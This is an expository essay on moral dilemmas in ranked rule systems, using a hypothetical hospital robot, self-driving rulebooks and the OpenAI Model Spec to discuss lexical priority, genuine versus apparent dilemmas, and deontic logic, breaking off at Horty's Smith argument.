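# Moral dilemmas in which every available action breaks a top-ranked rule

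## What a rule hierarchy leaves undecided

A rule hierarchy sorts rules into ranks, and several rules can share a rank. When a higher rule conflicts with a lower one, an agent following the hierarchy, whether a person, a hospital or a machine, keeps the higher one. This settles many conflicts, but it fails when rules in the top rank conflict and every available action breaks one of them, because nothing else in the hierarchy can override those rules. Moral philosophers call these cases moral dilemmas and have argued about them for about sixty years. Engineers now face them too, because they write ranked rules for self-driving cars and language models and must decide what these systems do when the ranking doesn't settle a conflict.

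### What ranking settles

The standard example of an easy clash comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates tests the idea that justice means telling the truth and giving back what one has received. In his example, a man borrows weapons from a friend of sound mind, who then goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates expects everyone to agree that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus, whose idea is being tested, agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reads the case as a conflict between two norms, repaying debts and protecting others from harm, in which protection takes priority. Ranking protection above repayment therefore settles the case, though the debt remains and the man can return the weapons once the friend is no longer dangerous.

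Under lexical priority, no amount of compliance with a lower rule makes up for breaking a higher one. Repaying a thousand debts would not justify one preventable injury. The name comes from the dictionary, as Rawls (1999) explains in *A Theory of Justice*. "Azure" comes before "badge" however late in the alphabet its other letters fall, because the second letter counts only between words that share the first. Lexical priority appeals to Rawls because nobody has to balance principles against each other.

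A lexical order is rigid. Rawls concedes that it seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment", and thinks that in general it cannot be strictly correct, only a good approximation under special conditions. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected more sharply in 1930 that preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not always, because the harm may be mild and the promise very important, and that most pairs of moral rules are like this. A designer can meet part of the objection by reserving the top tier for rules that should hold whatever else is at stake.

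OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such hierarchy. The Model Spec is the company's published set of rules for how its models should behave, and each rule or instruction in it has an authority level. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard safety boundary takes precedence over the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally takes precedence, because it outranks a default against abuse. OpenAI describes the rules that users and developers cannot override as a relatively small set, but Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, broke the document into 405 separate rules and found 190 of them at "root", the highest of five levels. When any two of those 190 rules conflict, rank cannot determine which one to follow.

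Clashes within one level occur in that document. A fairly harmless one is at the user level, the fourth of the five. Under one rule, the model should leave alone any part of a text that the user did not ask it to change; under another, code meant for use should run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only code, whatever it returns breaks one of the two rules. Xie and colleagues validated five such conflicts, which suggests that careful authors can write them without noticing. The other four concern legal constraints, output-only tasks, fictional portrayals and sycophantic reassurance.

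### Two ways for ranking to fail

Two different rules may share the top tier. Work on self-driving cars gives this case an exact form, in a formalism called rulebooks. Each rule there comes with a violation measure, a number that says how badly an option breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, lists three relations in which a pair of rules can stand:

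- strict priority, as when avoiding a collision comes before using the turn signals correctly;
- equal rank, as with staying inside the drivable area and respecting the lane direction;
- incomparability, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals, where neither rule ranks above the other and they are not equals either.

The order among rules then gives an order among options. Write *r*(*x*) for the degree to which option *x* breaks rule *r*. Option *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* breaks more than *y* does (*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*)), there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ that *x* breaks less (*r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)). *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) also uses this definition.

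Suppose the top tier contains two rules, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and that option *x* breaks only *r*₁ while option *y* breaks only *r*₂. Option *x* does worse on *r*₁, and no higher rule makes up for it, so *x* is not at least as good as *y*. The same argument with *r*₂ shows that *y* is not at least as good as *x*. The ranking therefore leaves the two options unordered, whether the rules are equal or incomparable. Wongpiromsarn gives an everyday example of conflicting safety requirements. On a highway where the limit is 65 miles an hour but most people drive at 80, keeping to the limit and keeping up with the traffic can each make an accident more likely.

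To resolve these dilemmas by ranking the rules more finely, until no two share a tier, the designer needs a reason to put one rule above the other. Sometimes more work will turn one up, but there may be none. Nair's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes two situations in which no act is the most important. The acts may be so different in kind that no sensible ranking exists, as perhaps with Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to fight with the resistance. Or the acts may matter equally, as when a person has made two equally important promises and can keep only one.

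Ranking rules more finely cannot resolve a conflict that arises within a single rule, as when someone has made two equal promises and can keep only one. The best-known case is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will be killed and that she must decide which. The rule that she must protect her child applies with equal force to both children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes no sense to say that a rule overrides itself. Sophie cannot escape the dilemma by refusing to choose, because the guards would then kill both children.

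Public rules for machines have the same problem. A German government commission, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), drew up rules for self-driving cars that rank people above property. In iMOVE Australia's summary, the protection of human life must always have top priority. This ranking does not settle a choice between one human life and another. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World’s First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes the commission's view that such decisions depend on the actual situation and so cannot be "clearly standardized".

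Whether the lower tiers can decide instead depends on what lexical priority means, and Rawls describes it in two ways that give different answers. In the main text, a principle does not come into play until the ones before it are "either fully met or do not apply". On that reading, a top-tier rule that no option can satisfy keeps every lower rule from applying, which is why Rawls wants the earlier principles to be ones that people can fulfil. A footnote compares the ordering to a dictionary's, where one moves on to the next letter whenever the earlier letters tie. On this second reading, a lower rule can decide between two options that do equally badly at the top, but not between *x* and *y* above, which fail on different rules rather than tying. The rulebook definition follows the dictionary reading. The difference goes unnoticed in ordinary cases, so a designer can easily fail to choose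 between the two readings.

### Kinds of dilemma

A moral dilemma is a case in which an agent faces requirements that cannot all be met and that nothing overrides. The last condition excludes the case of the borrowed weapons, where the duty to protect overrides the duty to repay. It also excludes Nair's example of a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a stranger drowning in a lake on the way. She should break the promise and save the stranger, and few people would find the choice hard.

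Philosophers disagree about whether morality itself ever creates dilemmas, but written rules certainly can. *Two types of moral dilemmas* (Vallentyne 1989) distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which several incompatible acts are each required, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every possible act is forbidden. Sartre's young man, if his predicament is a true dilemma, faces an obligation dilemma, and Sophie faces a prohibition dilemma. Vallentyne held that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (Vallentyne 1992) gives the example that matters most to a designer. If a club absolutely prohibits breaking promises, a member who makes two conflicting promises has no permissible option under its rules, yet the rules are not incoherent. A robot's rules can likewise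 forbid every possible act, whether or not morality ever does.

When every available act is forbidden, whether any of them is obligatory depends on what "obligatory" means. Vallentyne calls an act weakly obligatory if none of its alternatives is permissible, and strongly obligatory if, in addition, the act itself is permissible. In such a dilemma, every act is weakly obligatory and none is strongly obligatory, so neither definition singles out an act to perform. An agent that checks only whether the alternatives are forbidden would conclude that it must do each of several incompatible things.

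Two further labels apply across these categories. A conflict is symmetrical when a single rule makes the incompatible demands, as in Sophie's case. Greenspan (1983) retells a gentler example from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients equally in need of attention and ought to save each but cannot save both.

A tragic dilemma is a moral dilemma in which every option breaks a top-tier rule and causes grave harm or loss. Definitions vary slightly. The Christian ethicist Jackson-Meyer, quoted in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, requires "great harm", while the philosopher Lisa Tessman speaks of non-negotiable requirements, whose violation imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. There may still be a reason to prefer one option, as in the tragic dilemmas discussed in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having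 acted well?*, where both options are wrong.

A set of absolute rules can produce a prohibition dilemma only if at least one of them forbids letting something happen. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, points out that the usual candidates for absolute prohibition, such as murder, torture and mutilation, are all things that people do. An agent can always obey rules of that sort by doing nothing. For example, an agent who seems forced to choose between killing innocent A and killing innocent B can refrain from killing either. If some outside force makes refraining impossible, the agent is not acting freely, and the prohibition does not apply. Rajczi finds no good argument against an absolute rule that forbids letting something happen, though many people would say that no such rule can be absolute. Such a rule would be a natural one to write for a hospital.

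### The ward robot

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward holds one dose of an antidote that two patients, A and B, both need. The robot's top rule, the treatment rule, is never to let a patient die for lack of a treatment it holds. The dose must be given within ten minutes to work, but waiting until then does no harm. The nearest doctor is fifteen minutes away. The chances of death are as follows.

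| What the robot does | Chance that A dies | Chance that B dies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose to A | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gives the dose to B | 1 | 0.4 |
| Splits the dose | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing, or waits for the doctor | 1 | 1 |

Giving the whole dose to either patient means certain death for the other, and doing nothing means certain death for both. If the dose is split and the two deaths are independent, both patients survive 9 times in 100 (0.3 × 0.3). Splitting breaks the treatment rule for both patients even if they survive, because in this example the rule covers risk as well as outcome, and the robot breaks it by leaving a patient with a higher chance of death than the full dose would have given. The conflict is symmetrical, since the treatment rule alone generates it. It is a prohibition dilemma, and a tragic one because lives are at stake. It differs from Sophie's in that the options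 are not interchangeable, since the dose does more for A than for B.

In a variant, the scarce treatment is a machine, and the only one on the ward is already keeping A alive. To save B, the robot would have to disconnect A, which a second top-tier rule, the disconnection rule, forbids. If the robot leaves A on the machine, B dies and the robot has broken the treatment rule. If it moves the machine to B, A dies and the robot has broken the disconnection rule, and arguably the treatment rule as well. The conflict is now between two different rules, and if the robot does nothing, one patient dies instead of both.

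The disconnection rule has a close counterpart in recent German law. Section 5c of Germany's Protection Against Infection Act banned ex-post triage, in which doctors end one patient's treatment to save another who arrives later. Bremen's medical association, the Ärztekammer Bremen, recalls in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) that its board opposed the ban in 2022 for fear that it would badly restrict what doctors could do. The Federal Constitutional Court has since declared the section void, in an order published on November 4, 2025, because it infringed the occupational freedom of health workers (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). The defect was that the federal government had no power to make this rule. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, stresses that the court did not find the ban wrong in substance. Whether a hospital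 robot should have a disconnection rule in its top tier therefore remains an open question, and the German states may answer it differently from one another.

The designer of the ward robot must first decide how it will tell a real dilemma from one that would disappear on a closer look at the facts or the rules. The designer must then choose a logic that can state the conflict without absurd results, and a way to find such conflicts before the robot reaches the ward. For the conflicts that remain, the robot needs a fallback policy to follow when no option satisfies all its top-tier rules. It might do nothing, defer to the doctor, or choose the option that breaks the rules least. If options tie, the designer must settle whether the robot may draw lots and which facts about A and B it must ignore. The designer must also decide what the robot or the hospital owes the patient who lost out, and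 how to test that the robot behaves as intended.

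## Telling a real dilemma from an apparent one

Suppose the ward robot finds that every option on its list breaks a top-tier rule. It may be facing a moral dilemma, or its list may be too short, its rules badly worded or its information poor. Five checks help separate these cases. Most of them come from philosophers who think morality never leaves a blameless person without a right option, and who therefore have to explain why it seems to in so many cases. Aquinas, Kant, Mill, Sidgwick and Ross all held some version of this view, as Sayre-McCord (2013) recounts in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*. A designer can run the first four checks without agreeing with these philosophers. The philosophical dispute is about the fifth, which is whether the agent is really only required to do one thing or the other.

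### An option nobody listed

A case is a prohibition dilemma if every feasible option breaks a top-tier rule, meaning that for each option *x* there is a top-tier rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > 0. A single feasible option that scores zero on every top-tier rule is enough to rule this out. The table for the antidote case lists four options, but a real ward might offer more. The pharmacy may have a second dose, or a nurse two floors up may be carrying one. Waiting up to ten minutes harms neither patient, so the robot can spend most of that time asking for another dose, as long as it leaves enough time to give the one it has.

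Sometimes the missing option is delay, as with the borrowed weapons, which the man can return once his friend recovers. But any new option has to satisfy the same rules. Taking a dose from a third patient who needs it, for example, would only leave that patient without treatment instead.

The philosopher John Holbo offers a theoretical reason for this search. Some standard principles of deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, rule out dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holbo replies that these principles hold only in ideal worlds but are good advice in the real one, where an agent in a conflict should look for a permissible option even though there may not be one. Some interpreters of Aristotle, however, think that a virtuous person always has a virtuous course of action available and always sees it. A designer can't count on that, and has to set a point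 at which the robot stops looking.

### A rule with an unstated exception

If the list is complete, the next thing to check is the wording of the rules. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, distinguishes a prima facie duty from a duty proper to explain why it can be right to break a promise in order to help a stranger, such as missing a lunch date to save someone from drowning. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else about it mattered. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all its morally relevant features together. On this view, prima facie duties often conflict but duties proper never do, so an apparent dilemma is a conflict between prima facie duties that the agent has not yet finished weighing.

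For Ross, weighing duties involves more than adding up benefits. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, he thinks one should keep the promise. Helping becomes the duty only when it would do a great deal of good and the promise is comparatively trivial.

In 1977, Alan Donagan kept moral rules absolute by building the exceptions into them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that each rule has tacit conditions, so an apparently justified breach is a case the full rule never covered. This suits a top tier of rules better than Ross's account, which, if followed fully, leaves no top tier because any moral rule can give way in the right circumstances. But a designer who follows Donagan must write the conditions down in advance.

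In the variant with the machine, an exception might remove the conflict. Ross holds that the duty not to injure people is more binding than the duty to help them, and that it is not in general justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. If disconnecting A counts as killing, the treatment rule could require the robot to use any treatment it holds *unless a patient already depends on it*. The robot would then leave A on the machine and B would die, but the robot would have broken no top-tier rule. Not everyone would accept this exception. The doctors in Bremen who opposed Germany's ban on ex-post triage wanted to remain free to withdraw treatment from one patient and give it to another.

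The antidote case is harder, and a careless exception makes it worse. Suppose the rule says that the robot must treat a patient "unless another patient needs the same dose". Each patient's need then excuses the robot from treating the other, so it could let both die without breaking the rule. A safer wording is "unless it gives the dose to another patient who needs it", which excuses the robot only if it uses the dose. But the robot must then treat one patient or the other, and the fifth check examines that answer.

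### Ignorance of the facts, or of which rule prevails

An agent may also be unable to tell what it ought to do even though there is an answer. Philosophers call this an epistemic conflict, and both sides of the dispute agree that such conflicts happen. The agent may lack a fact. Some people read Sartre's young man this way. On their reading, he ought to join the fight against the Germans if he could be sure of making a difference to it, and he ought to stay with his mother if he would make almost none. On the ward, a blood test might show that A has swallowed a different poison, on which the antidote has no effect, in which case the robot has no treatment for A and the conflict disappears.

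Or the agent may know all the facts and still not know which requirement prevails. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, compares this with history or physics, where some evidence may support one hypothesis and some a rival, yet nobody concludes that neither is correct. Likewise, an opponent of dilemmas can maintain that there is something Sartre's young man should do without saying what it is. Ross expected this uncertainty to be permanent. He thought that the general principles of duty are self-evident, but that a judgment about a particular act is only a considered opinion, rather like a judgment about a poem's beauty. Whoever acts on such a judgment takes a moral risk, though reflection improves the odds of getting it right.

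This explanation shows that hard cases do not prove that dilemmas exist, but it applies only if one requirement really is more important than the other, and in some cases neither seems to be.

A designer can tell ignorance from a real dilemma by asking whether more information would help. If every option would still be forbidden with perfect knowledge of both patients' diagnoses and chances, the robot should stop running tests. Ignorance also differs from what the philosopher Thomas Hill calls a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory has a gap when it provides no way, even in principle, to determine what an agent should do in some situation. Such a theory has too few requirements for that situation, rather than too many, as in a dilemma. A robot may fail to produce a decision in all three cases, but each needs a different repair: more information for ignorance,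 a new rule for a gap, and a change to the existing rules or a fallback policy for a dilemma. The antidote case involves both a dilemma and a gap, because the treatment rule requires incompatible actions and nothing in the hierarchy determines which patient comes first.

### A conflict of the agent's own making

Someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises will have to break one of them. Aquinas accepted that an agent's own earlier wrong can lead to predicaments like this, and denied only that morality creates them by itself. McConnell likewise reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent. If the agent had to do something wrong to get into the conflict, the conflict was avoidable and gives no reason to think morality incoherent. Donagan accepted that self-imposed dilemmas exist on similar grounds.

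Hill didn't accept even those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hill's view that morality calls on people at every new moment "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". This view is more useful to a designer, whatever its merits as a theory. Suppose the ward had two doses in the morning and the robot, against its rules, gave one to a patient who didn't need it. The robot then caused the afternoon's conflict, but A and B are just as ill and it still has to do something. Its earlier error gives the hospital a fault to correct and may affect what the hospital owes afterwards, but it doesn't weaken either patient's claim to the dose.

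The fault may also lie with whoever wrote the rules. Sayre-McCord imagines a God who arranges things so that people cannot keep all the commandments, then condemns them for failing. He also imagines a legal system in which every possible act is a crime. In both cases, people would have a fair complaint against the rule-maker. If a robot's rules conflict in a situation its designers could have foreseen, the designers are at fault in the same way.

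### Doing one or the other

A symmetrical conflict can survive all these checks. Sophie, for example, has no better option, knows all she needs to know and has done nothing wrong. These are the hardest cases for people who deny that dilemmas are real, because both demands come from a single rule, which cannot outrank itself. The term "symmetrical" comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral Dilemmas* (1988), which argues that dilemmas are real.

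Opponents reply that she has a single disjunctive requirement, to save one child or the other. Nair credits Donagan with first pointing out, in 1984, that they should say this. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, grants that some conflicts between prima facie obligations are insoluble but holds that the only obligation in them is to satisfy one or the other. Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, reaches the same conclusion from the more general principle that a person ought to do the best they can, which Zimmerman admits is controversial. On this principle, if two acts tie for best, doing either is enough.

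Someone who can afford a meaningful gift to only one charity does no wrong by leaving out other worthy ones. The same is true of someone who can reach only one of two drowning people and saves that one.

Sayre-McCord turns the idea into a general argument. It applies to any moral theory that sometimes implies that an agent ought to do A and ought to do B when the agent cannot do both. An exception clause can replace these two obligations, whenever they conflict, with a single obligation to do either A or B, and leave the rest of the theory unchanged. Sayre-McCord calls the result the theory's "fairer counterpart", because it no longer requires the impossible. Most people who believe in dilemmas agree that such requirements are unfair, which is part of why they find dilemmas tragic. By their own standards, then, the counterpart is the better theory, and they should believe it.

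The obvious objection is that a theory can describe a better morality without describing morality more accurately. Sayre-McCord illustrates this with two people who spend a day working out what the law is and then discuss what it ought to be. Their improvements don't change the law. Sayre-McCord answers that morality is different from law, because finding a morally better set of principles is a reason to doubt that the earlier set was correct. That claim about morality is open to dispute, but a designer hardly needs it. The designer is deciding what the robot's rules ought to be, and can adopt a fairer set if one is available and nothing else is lost.

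In the antidote case, the fairer counterpart tells the robot to give the dose to A or to B, so it rightly condemns doing nothing. However, it may leave out the claim of the patient who goes untreated. Sayre-McCord says that choosing among equally needy people is no dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on one's help. But patients on a ward do seem to have such a claim on its staff and machines, much as a swimmer in trouble has a claim on the lifeguard and not on everyone else on the beach. This makes the comparison with charities weaker than it looks.

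The two patients' chances also differ. The rows of the table add up to 1.1 expected deaths if A gets the dose, 1.4 if B gets it, 1.4 if the robot splits it and 2 if the robot does nothing. McConnell thinks that if one option is the least evil, the agent ought to take it and the case is not a dilemma. If expected deaths decide which option is least evil, the robot must treat A, and its duty is not disjunctive. On Zimmerman's principle, the result depends on what "best" means. In *Moral obligation*, a book chapter published online in 2010, Zimmerman explains that it refers to an act's deontic value, its standing for purposes of obligation, which need not be the number of lives it saves. A hospital might hold that A's better odds give A no stronger claim than B. The two acts would tie, and the disjunctive requirement would apply, only on that view or if the dose helped B as much as A.

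Splitting the dose satisfies neither half of "give the dose to A or give it to B", yet it is the only option that could save both patients. Whoever writes the clause has to decide whether to allow it.

### When every act is forbidden

The treatment rule is a prohibition, although the example has so far treated it as two duties to rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers find the disjunctive answer less plausible for prohibition dilemmas than for obligation dilemmas. In the antidote case the difference is slight, because "do not let A die" and "do not let B die" become "do not let both die", and the robot behaves as before.

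The difference is large in the machine case. The disjunctive version requires the robot to keep either the disconnection rule or the treatment rule. Disconnecting A to save B would then comply, at least if saving B is enough to keep the treatment rule. Someone who thought disconnecting A was absolutely forbidden is unlikely to accept that B's illness made it permissible. An exception to a prohibition permits the very act the rule was there to prevent, whereas an agent who gives up one rescue for another leaves some good undone.

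Vallentyne explains why logic alone does not settle whether real dilemmas are possible. Earl Conee had argued that an act is obligatory only if the agent performs it in all the morally best lives still open to them. Two incompatible acts cannot both appear in all those lives, so they cannot both be obligatory. Vallentyne replies that this assumes morality requires the best. If it requires only what is good enough, the result depends on what "good enough" means. On a comparative reading, such as "at least as good as half of the alternatives", some option always passes. On a non-comparative reading, such as "breaks no moral constraint", it may be that no option passes. To rule out prohibition dilemmas, Conee's argument needs the further premise that every agent always has some good-enough life available, which believers in dilemmas deny.

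On the ward, giving the dose to A passes the comparative test easily. No option passes the non-comparative test that the treatment rule sets.

Lisa Tessman's account of morality is non-comparative in this way. She argues that non-negotiable requirements can conflict, and that an agent caught between them will fail morally whatever they do. Replacing two such requirements with a single requirement to meet one or the other would imply that the first rescue makes up for the second loss. Opponents can answer that a terrible loss need not be a wrong, and that it would be perverse to call Sophie a wrongdoer when she is a victim. Vallentyne concludes that no morally neutral argument can decide between the two sides, because they disagree about what the correct moral norms are. This seems right, so a designer cannot settle the question by choosing a formal logic.

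### Equal and incommensurable requirements

Nair distinguishes equally important acts from incommensurable ones, which are too different in kind to rank, to show where the appeal to ignorance fails. A designer needs this distinction because the two cases call for different treatment.

A small improvement to one option usually distinguishes an exact tie from a conflict like the one Sartre's young man faces. If the dose gave A and B exactly the same chance, new evidence that B's chance was slightly better would break the tie, at least for a hospital that goes by the odds. Sartre's young man would probably still be undecided after learning that the resistance has slightly better prospects than he thought, which suggests that his options were not exactly equal.

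If the requirements are equal, either option will do and the robot needs only a way to pick one. Sayre-McCord warns that this does not by itself make it right to toss a coin, since the agent may still have a duty to check that both options are permissible, or to choose in a way that reflects what is at stake. Exact equality is rare among real patients, so the designer has to specify which differences count and how large they must be. Otherwise the robot will choose between two lives based on a difference of a thousandth in an estimate that isn't accurate to a tenth.

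If the requirements are incommensurable, better estimates won't help. This may be true of the machine variant, where the options are to disconnect a patient or let a patient die untreated. A designer could give each violation a number and have the robot minimise the total. But the numbers would reflect the designer's decision about how bad disconnection is, and the robot's calculation would make that decision look like a measurement. It is better for someone with authority over the ward to make the decision openly.

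Mill hoped to avoid such dilemmas by finding a single ultimate principle to settle conflicts between the others. That would help when two different rules conflict, but Sayre-McCord points out that even a morality with only one rule, always to keep one's promises, can leave a person with no way to comply.

### Designing without a settled answer

The dispute is not close to ending. Thirty years after Brink argued for scepticism about dilemmas, Tanaka (2024), in *The logical possibility of moral dilemmas*, still finds that their reality in human life "seems indubitable". Each side can account for the standard examples, but only by giving up something plausible.

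The robot needs a fallback policy on either view. If the disjunctive answer is correct, it has more than one permissible option and has to choose among them. If dilemmas are real, it has no permissible option but still has to do something. Someone who believes in dilemmas can still think that some options are worse than others, and Tessman thinks there can be guidance about how to act in a real dilemma. The political philosopher Michael Walzer held that a politician may face one and should still put the good of the community first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this combination as strange, but it is workable for a machine, because the robot can give the dose to A and record that it has broken the treatment rule for B.

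A designer can therefore get the same act from the robot either by rewriting the rule as a disjunction or by keeping the strict rule and adding a fallback. The robot complies with the rewritten rule, so B's death is recorded as a violation only under the strict rule. A hospital that wants to hear about every such death has a practical reason to keep the strict rule.

The rewritten rule also gives a robot no reason to look for a second dose, since it can comply fully by treating either A or B with the one it has. In Sayre-McCord's version, the exception clause applies only when the agent cannot meet both obligations. A designer who uses the disjunctive form has to add that condition, and the robot should have to search for a way to save both patients before it may save only one.

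## How deontic logics treat obligations that cannot all be met

A hospital that keeps the strict treatment rule wants the robot to hold that it ought to give the dose to A and that it ought to give it to B. In the best-known formal logic of obligation, these two statements lead to a contradiction, and the simplest way to remove it makes every act obligatory, including discharging all the patients. Logicians have proposed several repairs since the 1960s, and each gives up some inference that looks harmless in ordinary cases.

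### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic adds an operator O, read "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. Let *a* stand for "the robot gives the full dose to A" and *b* for "the robot gives the full dose to B". The treatment rule then yields O*a* and O*b*. In terms of O, an act *p* is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory (O¬*p*), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬*p*).

The most studied system is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it as ordinary logic plus three principles:

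- If "*p* implies *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*).
- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. This is deontic consistency.
- Whatever logic can prove is obligatory. Few people defend this as a claim about morality, but it makes the mathematics easier.

Two more principles follow from these. Inheritance is the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. If *p* provably implies *q*, the third principle makes the implication obligatory, and the first then lets us derive O*q* from O*p*. Agglomeration is the principle that if *p* and *q* are each obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. It holds because "if *p*, then if *q*, then both" is provable and therefore obligatory, and applying the first principle twice gives O(*p* ∧ *q*).

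These rules can be pictured in terms of possible worlds, the ways the world might be. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one. Standard deontic logic assumes that at least one acceptable world always exists. On the ward, A and B would each get a full dose in an acceptable world, but the robot cannot bring about such a world with a single dose.

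The survey chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because the system is more a reference point than a standard. It also notes that the first systems ruled out all conflicts between norms.

### Two proofs that dilemmas are impossible

O*a* and O*b* do not contradict each other on their own, even if the robot cannot do both. Neither do O*a* and O¬*a*, because the contradictory of O*a* is ¬O*a*, "it is not the case that the robot ought to do *a*". Deriving a contradiction requires further principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas gives two proofs of a contradiction, which start from the same three premises but use different principles.

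The inheritance proof runs as follows, with □ for "necessarily":

1. O*a*: the robot ought to give the dose to A.
2. O*b*: the robot ought to give the dose to B.
3. The robot cannot do both.
4. □(*b* → ¬*a*): necessarily, if it gives the dose to B, it does not give it to A (from 3).
5. □(*b* → ¬*a*) → (O*b* → O¬*a*): this is inheritance, applied to these two acts.
6. O¬*a*: the robot ought not to give the dose to A (from 2, 4 and 5).
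7. ¬O¬*a*: it is not the case that it ought not to give the dose to A (from 1, by deontic consistency).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The necessity in line 4 is physical. It is logically possible for the robot to treat both patients, and only the supply of antidote prevents it. The proof therefore needs a stronger inheritance rule than standard deontic logic has, because the standard rule covers only logical consequences.

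The agglomeration proof keeps the three premises and continues differently:

1. O*a*.
2. O*b*.
3. The robot cannot do both.
4. (O*a* ∧ O*b*) → O(*a* ∧ *b*): this is agglomeration.
5. O(*a* ∧ *b*): the robot ought to give the full dose to both (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. If O(*a* ∧ *b*), then the robot can give the full dose to both: this is "ought implies can".
7. ¬O(*a* ∧ *b*): it is not the case that the robot ought to do both (from 3 and 6).

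Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

Opponents of dilemmas conclude that the three premises are never true together. Anyone who thinks they sometimes are must reject at least one principle in each proof. Philosophers have mostly argued about the agglomeration proof, probably because of an influential 1965 essay by Bernard Williams, but the inheritance proof is harder to resist. It seems true by definition that whatever is obligatory is permitted and that whatever is permitted is not forbidden, and deontic consistency follows from these two claims. E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes. He gave up "ought implies can" instead, which blocks the agglomeration proof but not the inheritance proof.

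A believer in dilemmas also needs a reason for rejecting a principle besides the dilemmas themselves, or the two sides are stuck. Inheritance faces objections that don't involve dilemmas. The historical chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013) traces one to Stephen Langton, who died in 1228. If a man visits his sick father, then his father is sick, but from the fact that the man ought to visit his sick father, it hardly follows that his father ought to be sick. (Langton's own example was about what the man wills, and the chapter restates it for obligation.) In a modern example, if John ought to mail a letter, then by inheritance he ought to mail it or burn it, which is odd because he could meet that second obligation by burning the letter.

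The proofs do not show that the treatment rule is inconsistent in the usual sense. Ruth Marcus suggested calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. The treatment rule meets this definition because people could obey it in a ward with plenty of antidote, but a robot with only one dose still cannot.

### Deontic explosion

A programmer might respond by deleting deontic consistency and "ought implies can" and letting the robot store both obligations. The two proofs then fail, but something worse replaces them. Let *x* be any statement at all:

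1. O*a* and O¬*a* (the second comes from O*b*, as in the inheritance proof).
2. O(*a* ∧ ¬*a*), by agglomeration.
3. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so *a* ∧ ¬*a* implies *x*.
4. O*x*, by inheritance.

Deontic explosion is the result that a single conflict of obligations makes everything obligatory. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) hold that a deontic logic tolerates conflicts only if the inference from O*a* ∧ O¬*a* to O*x* is invalid in it.

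A robot whose logic explodes can prove, for example, that it ought to discharge every patient on the ward, and also that it ought not to. If it is programmed to perform any act it can prove obligatory, it may do whatever comes first on its list. If it is programmed to perform only permitted acts, it will do nothing, because it can also prove that every act is forbidden. And if deontic consistency is still among its axioms, a conflict over one dose of antidote lets it derive a contradiction, and from that any statement at all, including false ones about which patients are in which beds.

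Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently defined obligation in terms of a single statement *d*, "all normative demands are met", so that *p* is obligatory if *d* necessarily implies *p*. When the demands cannot all be met, *d* is impossible, and an impossible statement implies everything, so everything becomes obligatory. Kanger and Anderson avoided this by assuming that *d* is always possible, which is false when every available action breaks a top-ranked rule. Planning software can make the same error without an obligation operator. If a program counts an act as required whenever every rule-abiding plan contains it, then every act is required when there are no rule-abiding plans, because none omits it.

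### The Smith argument, and why it is hard to keep

A logic can easily avoid the explosion by being so weak that it allows almost no inferences. Logicians therefore test each repair with an argument that any usable logic should allow. John Horty introduced the usual one in 1994. Its premises are that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and that Smith ought not to fight in the army. Its conclusion is that Smith ought to perform alternative national service.

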